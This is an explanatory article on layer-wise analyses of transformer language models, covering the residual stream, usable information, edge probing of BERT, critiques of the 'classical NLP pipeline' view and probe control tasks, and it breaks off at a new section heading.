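# Is knowledge in large language models passed upward from layer to layer? The evidence from layer-wise analyses

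## What it means for knowledge to move upward through a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Almost all such models use the transformer, an architecture in which the text passes through a stack of similar processing stages called layers. Small models have a dozen layers, and GPT-3 has 96. People often say that the lower layers deal with word forms and grammar, that the higher layers build meaning on top of that, and that the model picks up memorised facts somewhere in the stack and carries them to the answer at the top. This account combines several claims. The architecture guarantees one of them, and the others need different kinds of evidence.

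### From tokens to a prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model keeps one vector for each token's position in the text, and every layer updates all of these vectors. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

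Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part brings in material from other positions: it computes a weight for every position it has access to, and adds up transformed copies of their vectors in those proportions. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, layer $l$ updates position $i$ like this:

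$$m_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_i^{l-1})$$

$$h_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}(m_i^{l})$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, and $m_i^l$ is the halfway point between the two parts. (Both parts also rescale their input, which the formulas leave out.)

Each layer's attention and feed-forward parts add to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so the hidden state at any layer equals the token's embedding plus everything the layers so far have written at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what they take in.

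At the top, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last hidden state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since the hidden state is a sum and the unembedding $W_U$ is linear, the scores are a sum too. For the last position $n$ in a model with $L$ layers:

$$\text{logits} = h_n^{L} W_U = h_n^{0} W_U + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{Attn}_n^{l}\, W_U + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{FFN}_n^{l}\, W_U$$

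So every layer contributes to the output both directly and through the layers above it. This doesn't quite fit the ladder picture, in which each rung leads only to the next.

### What the architecture fixes

The update formula makes every left-to-right transformer "bottom-up" in one sense. A hidden state at layer $l$ depends on layer $l-1$, and through it on the layers below, at the same position and earlier ones. During one forward pass (a single run of the text through the stack), information never travels from a higher layer to a lower one or from a later position to an earlier one. This is true whatever the model has learned, even if its weights are random, so finding upward flow in this sense only confirms the architecture.

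This restriction limits how well a model can keep track of changing information. By the time a left-to-right model processes the tenth token of a text it is writing, it has already computed top-layer states for the first nine, but the lower layers at the tenth position cannot access them. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, built a variant in which every layer attends to a blend of all layers at past positions. They compared it with an ordinary transformer on small tasks, including one that required following a program of 100 statements that set, change and print three variables, sometimes conditionally. The ordinary transformer reached 33.7% accuracy with four layers and 47.4% with eight, while the feedback variant reached 99.1%. In the ordinary model, each time a statement changes a variable, the new value is available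 only one layer further up, so the model can follow only as many successive changes as its layers allow. These were toy tasks, but large left-to-right models of the standard design have the same restriction.

Information from the upper layers can return to the bottom only when the model generates text. The model picks a token from the probabilities at the top, and that token's embedding enters at the bottom of the next position. The information can then pass through every layer again, but only as much as the choice of one token can express, which is at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

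Much of the early evidence for the ladder picture comes from transformers like BERT, in which every position attends to the whole input at every layer, not just to earlier positions. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked out 15% of the tokens in each text, hid most of those, and trained a model of 12 or 24 layers to restore them from the words on both sides. Lower layers still feed higher ones and never the reverse.

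What a hidden state can contain depends on whether the model reads context in both directions or only from left to right. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "love is blind", where only the context shows that "love" is a noun. In BERT, the hidden state over "love" can reflect this from the first layer on. In a left-to-right model it can't do so at any layer, because the words that show the part of speech come later, and the vector over "love" would be the same if the sentence were "love your neighbour". The earliest position where the model could work out the part of speech is "is". A finding about BERT such as "part of speech becomes readable at layer 4" therefore has to be checked again before it is applied to a GPT-style model.

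### Three claims that could be false

Apart from the trivial sense, saying that knowledge moves upward through a transformer can mean at least three things, each of which could be false for a given model.

The order claim is that simpler information becomes readable at lower layers than more complex information. In the best-known study of this claim, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that the regions of BERT most responsible for parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) came in that order. Newer models show a similar but coarser pattern. In the six that *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) covers, information about meaning generally peaks at higher layers than information about form. The pattern may also depend partly on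 training, since *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) describes the "bottom-up accumulation" in earlier studies as dependent on the training objective.

The dependence claim is stronger. It holds that upper layers compute their information from what lower layers have computed, so that a model would need the parse, for example, to get the semantic roles. Order alone doesn't establish this. Suppose that parts of speech become readable at layer 3 and coreference at layer 9. Layer 9 may have used the parts of speech, or it may have used only the word identities, which can still be present in the residual stream. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) similarly suggests that certain semantic phenomena probably appear in higher layers because they happen to help with the training task, not because those layers exist to encode meaning. Showing dependence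 requires tracing a connection between layers. *Talking Heads* does this for a narrow case, a mechanism in two language models through which early layers write a feature into a small subspace of the residual stream and later layers read it.

Tenney and colleagues found that the order held on average, but that BERT often used higher-level information to revise a low-level decision about an individual sentence, which a strict layer-by-layer order would not allow. Lower layers receive nothing from higher ones, so a higher layer must have overwritten the earlier decision. This means that low-level processing happens in high layers too.

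The transport claim is that a model retrieves a fact at some lower or middle layer, carries it upward and turns it into the answer, as when it completes "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" with "Paris". The residual stream makes this easy, since whatever a layer adds stays by default. But a fact could stay in the stream unused while other layers produce the answer independently.

These claims involve two kinds of knowledge. Linguistic knowledge here is mostly about the text at hand, such as whether "love" is a noun or what "it" refers to, and the model infers it from that text. Factual knowledge, such as where the Eiffel Tower stands, has to come from the weights when the prompt doesn't state it. One influential view, which Ferrando and colleagues summarise, treats the feed-forward parts as a store of keys and values. Each key detects a pattern in the hidden state, and the matching value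 is a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.

### Why a higher layer never contains more

A layer cannot contain more information, in the standard mathematical sense, than the layer below it.

Mutual information, written $I(Y;X)$, measures in bits how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$, for an observer with unlimited computing power. Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ some property of it, and $H^l$ the hidden states of layer $l$ at all positions together. The model computes each layer from the one below and from nothing else, since its weights are fixed. The data processing inequality then gives

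$$I(Y;H^{l+1}) \le I(Y;H^{l}) \le I(Y;X).$$

Processing can lose information but can't create it, so a whole layer never contains more information about the input than the layer below. The information at a single position can still grow, because attention can bring in information from other positions. For example, the vector over "is" starts out with information about "is" alone, and attention can then add information about other words in the input.

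In practice very little seems to get lost either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a left-to-right transformer two different prompts almost surely never produce the same final hidden state at the last position. A collision would require weights that random initialisation has probability zero of producing and that ordinary training doesn't lead to. They also compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, layer by layer in several models and found no collision. Given the hidden states of a single layer of GPT-2 Small, their search algorithm reconstructed all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly.

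In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts lay 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. A gap of 0.001 shows that the representations differ, but not that later layers can use the difference. Still, the inequality is close to an equality. If every layer retains the whole input, the amount of information can't distinguish one layer from another. Pimentel and colleagues drew the same conclusion for BERT. On the mild assumption that no two of its hidden states coincide, they argued that its representations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. They took this to cast doubt on the search for syntax in hidden states, at least until somebody defined "ease of extraction".

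### Usable information

Yet layers clearly differ. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found the same puzzle in image recognition. They trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each block of ResNet-50, and the error fell at almost every block, from 94% after the first to 31% after the last. Later blocks cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, so the error fell because they held that information in a form that a linear classifier could use more easily.

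Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, for instance all linear ones. The usable information that a representation $H$ has about $Y$ is the family's best loss without the representation minus its best loss with it:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[H](Y)\right]$$

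The term $f[H](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the correct answer given $H$, and $f[\varnothing](Y)$ is the probability it assigns given no input. The infimum, $\inf$, is the lowest average loss that predictors in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach or approach. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the formula reduces to mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is restricted, the data processing inequality no longer applies, and computation can create usable information. Decryption is the standard example, because the ciphertext already determines the plaintext, but nobody can recover the plaintext without the key.

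The smallest example of this in a transformer has two tokens, $a$ followed by $b$, each a random bit. Let $Y$ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Before the model sees either bit, its best prediction is to give 0 and 1 equal probability, for a loss of 1 bit. The two bits together determine $Y$, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it.

A linear predictor gets none of that. It computes a score $z(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and converts it into a probability that $Y=1$. To be right, it needs low scores for the matching pairs and high scores for the differing ones. But whatever the weights,

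$$z(0,0) + z(1,1) = z(0,1) + z(1,0),$$

so it can't push one side down and the other up. The logistic loss is convex, which means that leaning toward any of the four cases costs at least as much on the others as it gains. The best the predictor can do is to say 50:50 every time. Its loss stays at 1 bit, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Now suppose a layer's attention copies $a$ next to $b$ at the second position. The feed-forward part then computes $\max(0, a+b) - 2\max(0, a+b-1)$, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four cases, the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$. A linear predictor can use this number to get its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is now 1 bit.

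| Stage at the second position | What the vector holds | Mutual information with the exclusive-or | Usable by a linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $b$ | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| After attention | $a$, $b$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| After the feed-forward part | $a$, $b$, exclusive-or | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Together, the two positions held 1 bit of mutual information from the start. That information became more accessible only relative to the chosen family of predictors, since a predictor with a small hidden layer would have recovered the full bit one stage earlier. "Readable at layer 9" therefore always means readable with a particular kind of tool, whether a probe (a small classifier trained on the hidden states) or a readout that turns the hidden states into words.

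The same applies to facts. Given the weights, the prompt about the Eiffel Tower already determines the answer in Shannon's sense, much as the ciphertext determines the message given the key. Retrieving "Paris" adds no information about the input to the layer, but it can let a simple reader find an answer it could not have found before.

However, information need not keep becoming more accessible from layer to layer. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used linear predictors to measure usable information, in bits, at each of the twelve layers of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Under the usual comparison with the input embeddings, information about parts of speech declined in the later layers. Most of the decline was in information that a word's identity alone provides, while information that depends on context stayed readable in much higher layers.

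## Probing classifiers and the order of linguistic information

Most of the evidence for the order claim comes from probes, which researchers train on each layer to find where a linguistic property becomes readable. The "classical NLP pipeline" that Tenney and colleagues saw in BERT is how engineers once built language software. One program tagged the parts of speech, another used the tags to parse the sentence, and others used the parse to find semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues measured the order of these tasks in BERT in two ways, and the two methods gave quite different layers for the same tasks.

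### Edge probing

The method comes from *What do you learn from context?* (2019), which put a range of annotation tasks into one format so that a single kind of classifier could handle them all. The classifier receives one or two spans of a sentence (a span is a run of neighbouring tokens) and has to predict a label, either for the one span or for the relation between the two. Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks of this kind. Applied to the invented sentence "In Lisbon, Maria burned the soup in the pot, and she apologised", they would look roughly like this:

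| Task | Span or spans | Label to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "burned" | past-tense verb |
| Constituents | "in the pot" | prepositional phrase |
| Dependencies | "soup", "burned" | object of the verb |
| Entities | "Lisbon" | place |
| Semantic roles | "burned", "the soup" | thing affected |
| Coreference | "Maria", "she" | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | "burned", "Maria" | traits of the participant, such as being aware of the event |
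| Relation classification | "soup", "pot" | content and container |

The classifier receives only the hidden states inside the target spans, so it labels "soup" and "burned" without direct access to the words around them. If it succeeds, either the two words alone are enough to predict the label, or BERT's attention has already brought enough of the context into those positions.

Tenney and colleagues also froze BERT's pre-trained weights and trained only the classifiers. Training BERT as well could have changed its hidden states to suit each task, and the results would then have described the retrained model rather than the pre-trained one.

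### Two ways to put a task at a layer

BERT-large has 24 layers, plus the embeddings, which count as layer 0. Tenney and colleagues gave the classifier a weighted average of all of them, with weights that training adjusts along with the rest of the classifier:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{l=0}^{L} s_l \, h_i^{l}$$

The mixing weights $s_l$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ is a learned scaling factor. Each task has its own set of weights. A large weight suggests that the layer holds much of what the task needs, and the average layer number under these weights is the task's centre of gravity:

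$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{l=0}^{L} l \, s_l$$

These weights show which layers a classifier uses when it has access to all of them, but not how many layers up from the bottom of BERT it needs to predict the right label. Testing each layer alone wouldn't answer this either, because the information may be spread across several layers, and a higher layer may lose information that a lower one contained.

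So Tenney and colleagues trained a series of classifiers for each task. The classifier numbered $l$ mixes layers 0 to $l$ and nothing above. The one numbered 0 has only the embeddings, which don't depend on context, and the last has everything. The gain from layer $l$ is the improvement in score when the classifier gets that layer as well. (The score is F1, a measure that combines how many of the predicted labels are right with how many of the right labels the classifier finds.)

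$$\Delta_l = \text{Score}_l - \text{Score}_{l-1} \qquad\qquad \text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l \, \Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta_l}$$

The expected layer is roughly the average depth at which an example first gets its correct label. It excludes examples that the embeddings alone solve and those that no layer solves.

An invented model with three layers shows how far apart the two numbers can lie:

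| Layer | Cumulative score | Gain | Layer × gain | Mixing weight | Layer × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – | – | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 15 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | | 30 | 45 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The expected layer is 45/30 = 1.5, and the centre of gravity is 2.2. Two thirds of the improvement comes from adding layer 1, yet the full classifier takes half of its input from layer 3. These results are compatible because layer 1 is enough for most of the examples, but layer 3 may hold the same information in a form that also works for the harder ones.

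Both numbers have weaknesses. The residual stream carries the output of earlier layers forward, so a classifier that relies on layer 3 may be using something that layer 1 computed. The centre of gravity therefore can't identify the layer where the computation happened.

The expected layer depends on the mix of easy and hard examples in the dataset. Suppose a model resolves the easy cases of some property at layer 1 and the hard cases at layer 3. If 80% of the cases are easy, the expected layer is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If only 20% are easy, it is 2.6. A second property that the model always resolves at layer 2 would come after the first property in the first dataset and before it in the second, even though the model is the same.

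### The order in BERT

On both measures that Tenney and colleagues used, parts of speech came first and coreference last, with constituents, dependencies and semantic roles in between. The smaller, 12-layer BERT showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth.

The remaining tasks fit this pattern less well. For entity labels, the classifier could label many examples correctly by layer 1, and its performance kept improving slightly through much higher layers. For proto-roles and relation classification, the classifier spread its weights almost evenly across layers, and performance improved gradually over nearly all of them. Tenney and colleagues concluded that syntactic information is easier to locate than semantic information. They left open whether BERT has trouble representing these semantic properties or whether the properties are harder to locate in a particular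 layer. Either way, it is only loosely accurate to say that semantic information is in the upper layers, because much of it is not concentrated in any particular layers.

The measures differ widely in BERT-large, where the biggest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7 but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow statistics, which let a classifier guess many cases, so that only the difficult ones need later layers. For example, the embeddings alone gave the right part-of-speech tag for 89% of the words in the data they examined sentence by sentence. They also noticed that the highest weights tend to fall on, or just after, the last layers that improve the score.

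So a statement like "BERT does its parsing at layer 5" has no definite meaning until we know which measure it is based on. The two measures do agree on the sequence of averages, and this finding is the most defensible form of the order claim.

Tenney and colleagues tracked how the predictions of their cumulative classifiers changed from layer to layer in individual sentences chosen for their ambiguity. One sentence, about baseball, begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". With only the lower layers available, the entity classifier labelled "toronto" as a place. Once higher layers were added, the role classifier identified "toronto" as the thing smoked, sports slang for beaten, and the entity label then changed to an organisation, the team.

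The other sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". At first the classifiers treated "today" as a common noun, a date and an expression of time. Later they treated "china today" as a proper name, then as an organisation, and finally as the agent that did the blacking out. (The model they used reads everything in lower case, so the capitals that would have helped a human reader were missing.)

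In the Toronto sentence, the semantic role, a "higher" property, settled before the entity type, a "lower" one. BERT may have used the role to correct the entity type. But the evidence is only that the outputs of two separately trained classifiers changed at neighbouring depths, and something else, such as information from the words "playoffs" and "hits" reaching the position of "toronto", could have changed both. The two example sentences also don't show how often such revisions happen.

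### The same idea in other models and with other tasks

The idea that deeper layers hold more complex information is older than BERT. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Contextualized Word Representations*, introduced ELMo, a language model with two layers of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. They found that the first layer was better for predicting parts of speech and the second for telling apart the senses of a word. In the same year, Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer found what they called a soft hierarchy in other recurrent networks. Information about parts of speech appeared in the lower layers, followed in higher layers by information about the phrase directly above a word in the parse tree, then the phrase above that, and so on. These results show that the order can arise without a transformer.

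Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, reached a similar conclusion about BERT with a different method. They used probing tasks in which a classifier predicts a property of a whole sentence, such as its length or the depth of its parse tree. The classifiers predicted surface properties best from the lower layers, syntactic properties from the middle layers and semantic properties from the higher layers.

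But the conclusion depends partly on how a study groups its tasks. The suite classes the tense of the main verb and the number of its subject as semantic. Other studies treat tense and number as inflection, which belongs to word form, near the bottom of the traditional hierarchy. A tense probe that performs best in the upper layers therefore supports the pipeline under the first classification and counts against it under the second.

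De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, tested whether the pattern holds outside English. They used edge probing on BERTje, a BERT trained only on Dutch, and on multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing, named entities and coreference, all in Dutch. Both models roughly followed the pipeline, but multilingual BERT's mixing weights peaked at a lower layer than BERTje's on every task. Two models with the same design and number of layers can thus handle the same task at different layers, so a layer number from one model can't be assumed to apply to another.

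In both models the weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 and then fell. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the top layers have to turn general information back into particular word pieces, because the model's task is to restore the words of the input. If so, the upper layers move back toward individual words rather than up to a higher level of understanding. The researchers also point out that the centre of gravity matches the peak of the weights only when the weights form a roughly symmetrical hump.

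The most useful part of their study is a close look at one task. They trained a separate part-of-speech probe on each of the 13 levels of both models, counting the embeddings, which makes 26 probes. All 26 gave the right tag for 85% of the test words. De Vries and colleagues then examined the 1,720 words that at least one probe got wrong, and found that "part of speech" doesn't behave as one thing:

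- Closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, improved over the first six layers and mostly stayed readable afterwards.
- Nouns and proper nouns became readable quickly. In multilingual BERT they stayed fairly stable, while in BERTje they declined somewhat after their peak.
- Verbs kept improving for more layers than nouns did.
- Adjectives and adverbs got worse in the later layers, where the probes found it harder to tell them from other words.

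The types of error also changed across layers. In the lower half of the models, the probes more often mistook verbs for determiners, and in the upper half they more often mistook nouns for adjectives. A single score per layer can miss this change, because new errors can replace old ones while the total stays the same. If part-of-speech tagging, the easiest task in the pipeline, extends over most of the layers and develops differently for different word classes, then the claim that part of speech comes first is true mainly of an average.

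### The case against layer depth

Averages may also rest on differences between layers that are too small to be reliable. In de Vries and colleagues' study, accuracy for named entities ranged only from 97.9% to 99.1% across all layers and both models. A probe starts training from random weights, so its score can shift a little from run to run. When neighbouring layers differ by a fraction of a point, researchers need repeated runs to show that one is really better. Some of the gains in the Dutch study were even negative, although a classifier with one more layer to draw on should never do worse. De Vries and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting.

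In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the probes from the two studies that had done most to establish the pipeline, one by Jawahar and colleagues and the other by Tenney and colleagues. They concluded that the separation into surface, syntactic and semantic layers lacks conclusive empirical support.

They then built a probe of their own, GridLoc, which can take into account token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers. Each of these can matter for what a layer-wise curve seems to show:

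- Token position matters because edge probing, with only the target spans to go on, can't tell whether the same information was available earlier at some other word. Suppose a property is readable over the verb at layer 3 and over its object at layer 8. A probe on the object will put it at layer 8, and the difference reflects where the researcher looked.
- The training round matters because a probe's mixing weights change while it learns. A preference for one layer that exists only at the end of training is weaker evidence than one that holds throughout.
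- The random seed sets the probe's starting weights, among other things. If another seed moves the favourite layer, the favourite layer says more about the probe than about BERT.

Using GridLoc, Niu and colleagues found regularities stronger than those tied to layer depth. This is their main reason for rejecting depth as the explanation. They call appeals to depth "pseudo-cognitive", which is harsh but fits the way people talk about layers as if they were stages of comprehension. They still think BERT's structure has a linguistic basis, but a more nuanced one than layers alone can explain.

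The Toronto sentence and the adjectives were already evidence against the strict version of the pipeline, in which each layer or block of layers has its own linguistic function. The weaker version, in which the averages for parts of speech and coreference lie in the expected order, is harder to reject, because Tenney and colleagues found that order with two measures and de Vries and colleagues found roughly the same order in other models. But those studies share a probe design, with the same restriction to target spans, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

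### Newer and larger models

This evidence all comes from BERT and its relatives, which are small by present standards and use context from both directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) covered 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. Most of the newer ones use only the preceding context.

The paper has had two titles, with different results under each. *Echoes of BERT* used eight tasks in the manner of Tenney and colleagues and found clearly the same order in BERT, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, with syntax in the early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations late. Li and Subramani posted a version titled *Model Internal Sleuthing* in August 2025 and published the latest version, with the same title but a slightly different subtitle, at the ACL conference in July 2026. Under this title, the paper's argument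 rests on only two properties, the lemma (the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked") and inflection (such as tense or number).

The eight-task result may still be right, but the published paper doesn't build on it. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that the pipeline reappears in modern models therefore has to specify *Echoes of BERT*. The results below come from *Model Internal Sleuthing*.

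Li and Subramani trained classifiers on the hidden state at the last token of each word in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish sentences. One classifier was linear, and another was a small neural network with 64 hidden units. The linear classifier recovered the lemma with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers, then got steadily worse. In DeBERTa-v3-Large, a later relative of BERT, its accuracy fell from about 90% to 30%, and for Turkish it fell from 95% to 25%. The small network's accuracy fell less, so some of the lemma information was still there in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

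By contrast, both classifiers identified inflection correctly 90% to 100% of the time at every layer in most languages, and accuracy was only a little lower in Turkish. The pattern held in all six languages and in old and new models, before and after instruction training.

Li and Subramani present the contrast as an extension of the hierarchical view to more languages. It partly fits that view, since word identity is easiest to read in the lowest layers. But the pipeline account claims that information becomes readable in higher layers, and both properties here are readable from the start. Only word identity becomes harder to read in later layers.

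That isn't surprising, because the spelling "walked" indicates both the lemma and the past tense, and the embedding alone can hold both before the first layer. The informative cases are forms like "walk", which can be infinitive or present tense depending on the surrounding words. The model has to compute the answer from context, and a probe could show at which layer it appears. Li and Subramani note that they didn't examine such ambiguous forms.

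Even the finding that accuracy for inflection stays flat across layers depends partly on the classifier. With random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, accuracy was lower, between 65% and 90%, and declined from layer to layer. The definition of usable information makes this dependence on the family of predictors explicit.

Li and Subramani also mention *Decoding Probing*, a 2024 study of GPT-2 by He, Chen and colleagues. It used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and found that GPT-2 captures syntactic structure in the first third of its layers. Features of word form were harder to decode than pure syntax, although on the traditional account they should be easier. Together with the results for the six newer models in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, where form generally peaks in lower layers than meaning, this gives some support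 for a coarse split between form and meaning in left-to-right models, but much less for the full sequence from parts of speech to coreference.

### What a count of many studies adds

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on what transformer language models know about syntax, with a cut-off of July 2025. Across 56 studies that used probes, the probes most often did best in the middle layers. The studies typically describe syntax as stronger there, without treating it as absent from other layers. Graichen and colleagues prefer to describe the changes across layers as gradual and overlapping rather than as a strict pipeline with separate modules.

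The count is helpful because it doesn't depend on a single experiment, but Graichen and colleagues note that the line between "middle" and "upper" layers is somewhat subjective and varies from study to study. English is the only language in 69% of the articles. BERT alone accounts for 30% of all results in their database, and BERT with its variants for 58%, so the pattern's recurrence across 56 studies partly reflects repeated tests of the same few models.

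The count also can't confirm on its own that syntax comes before meaning, because it covers only syntax. Confirming the order would require the peaks for meaning in the same models, found by the same measure. Syntax can become readable early in a model and still peak in the middle layers. In BERT-large, most of the gains for many tasks came in the lowest third of the layers, but the classifiers relied most on later layers.

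Graichen and colleagues also found that 85% of 147 studies with probes reported recovering syntactic information, though studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Success hardly varied with the grammatical phenomenon. Models' accuracy varies more on BLiMP, a test in which a model should give the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability. The median is above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for several phenomena where grammar and meaning interact, such as which noun a word like "themselves" can refer to. Probes find the information about equally often in both cases, which Graichen and colleagues consider a further reason not to take a successful probe as a measure of how good a model's syntactic representations are, or of whether the model uses them.

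## Testing whether a model uses what a probe can read

A probe can accurately predict a property that the model never uses. A powerful probe can also learn the task from its own training examples, even when the hidden states encode little more than the identity of each word. In both cases, probe accuracy can vary across layers just as it would if the model had computed the property and passed it on.

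Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe could read a property that was useless for a model's task. They trained sentence encoders (networks that turn a sentence into a vector) to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help with the judgement. They then trained a probe to tell past from present in the encoders' vectors. For one encoder, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the encoder had been trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

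Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead and trained the encoders on the full data, accuracy on tense was only 60% to 63%. The encoders were recurrent networks and plain sums of word vectors, not transformers. But the residual stream makes it even easier for a transformer to keep information that it doesn't use.

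### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For parts of speech it works like this:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 real ones.
2. Label the whole corpus with these tags, so that a word has the same tag wherever it occurs. "Walk" might be a determiner in every sentence.
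3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

When researchers assign each word a random tag, a probe can learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. If it predicts these tags nearly as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones could also come from memorisation.

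Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, the recurrent model whose first layer had seemed better than its second for parts of speech. They used two probes, a linear one and a small neural network with 1,000 hidden units, and ran both on an untrained network for comparison.

| Hidden states | Linear probe: accuracy (%) | Linear probe: selectivity | Small network: accuracy (%) | Small network: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
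| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The small network got 92.8% of the random tags right at layer 1, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% on the real tags. Cutting it to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. The control task for dependency parsing attaches each word to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. The same kind of network learned this random rule slightly better than the real syntax (93.0% against 92.3%).

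Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. For parts of speech, layer 1 leads by 0.6 points in accuracy, but layer 2 leads by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that word identity is easier to read at layer 1 and that the probes use it as a shortcut. For dependencies, however, the simplest probe had slightly higher selectivity at layer 1 (6.7) than at layer 2 (6.2).

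Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task gives each word only one tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which they argue makes it unlike any linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't encode a random task. That assumption is doubtful, since a hidden state that identifies the word already supplies everything the task requires except the list of which tag goes with which word.

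*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels and the probe together. A probe that has to memorise its answers then gets a higher bit count, and researchers don't need to tune its size first.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to part-of-speech tagging almost unchanged. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat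 this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Even if that is right, it only means that the model, rather than the probe, computed the property. The property may still have no effect on anything the model does next.

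### Removing a property from the hidden states

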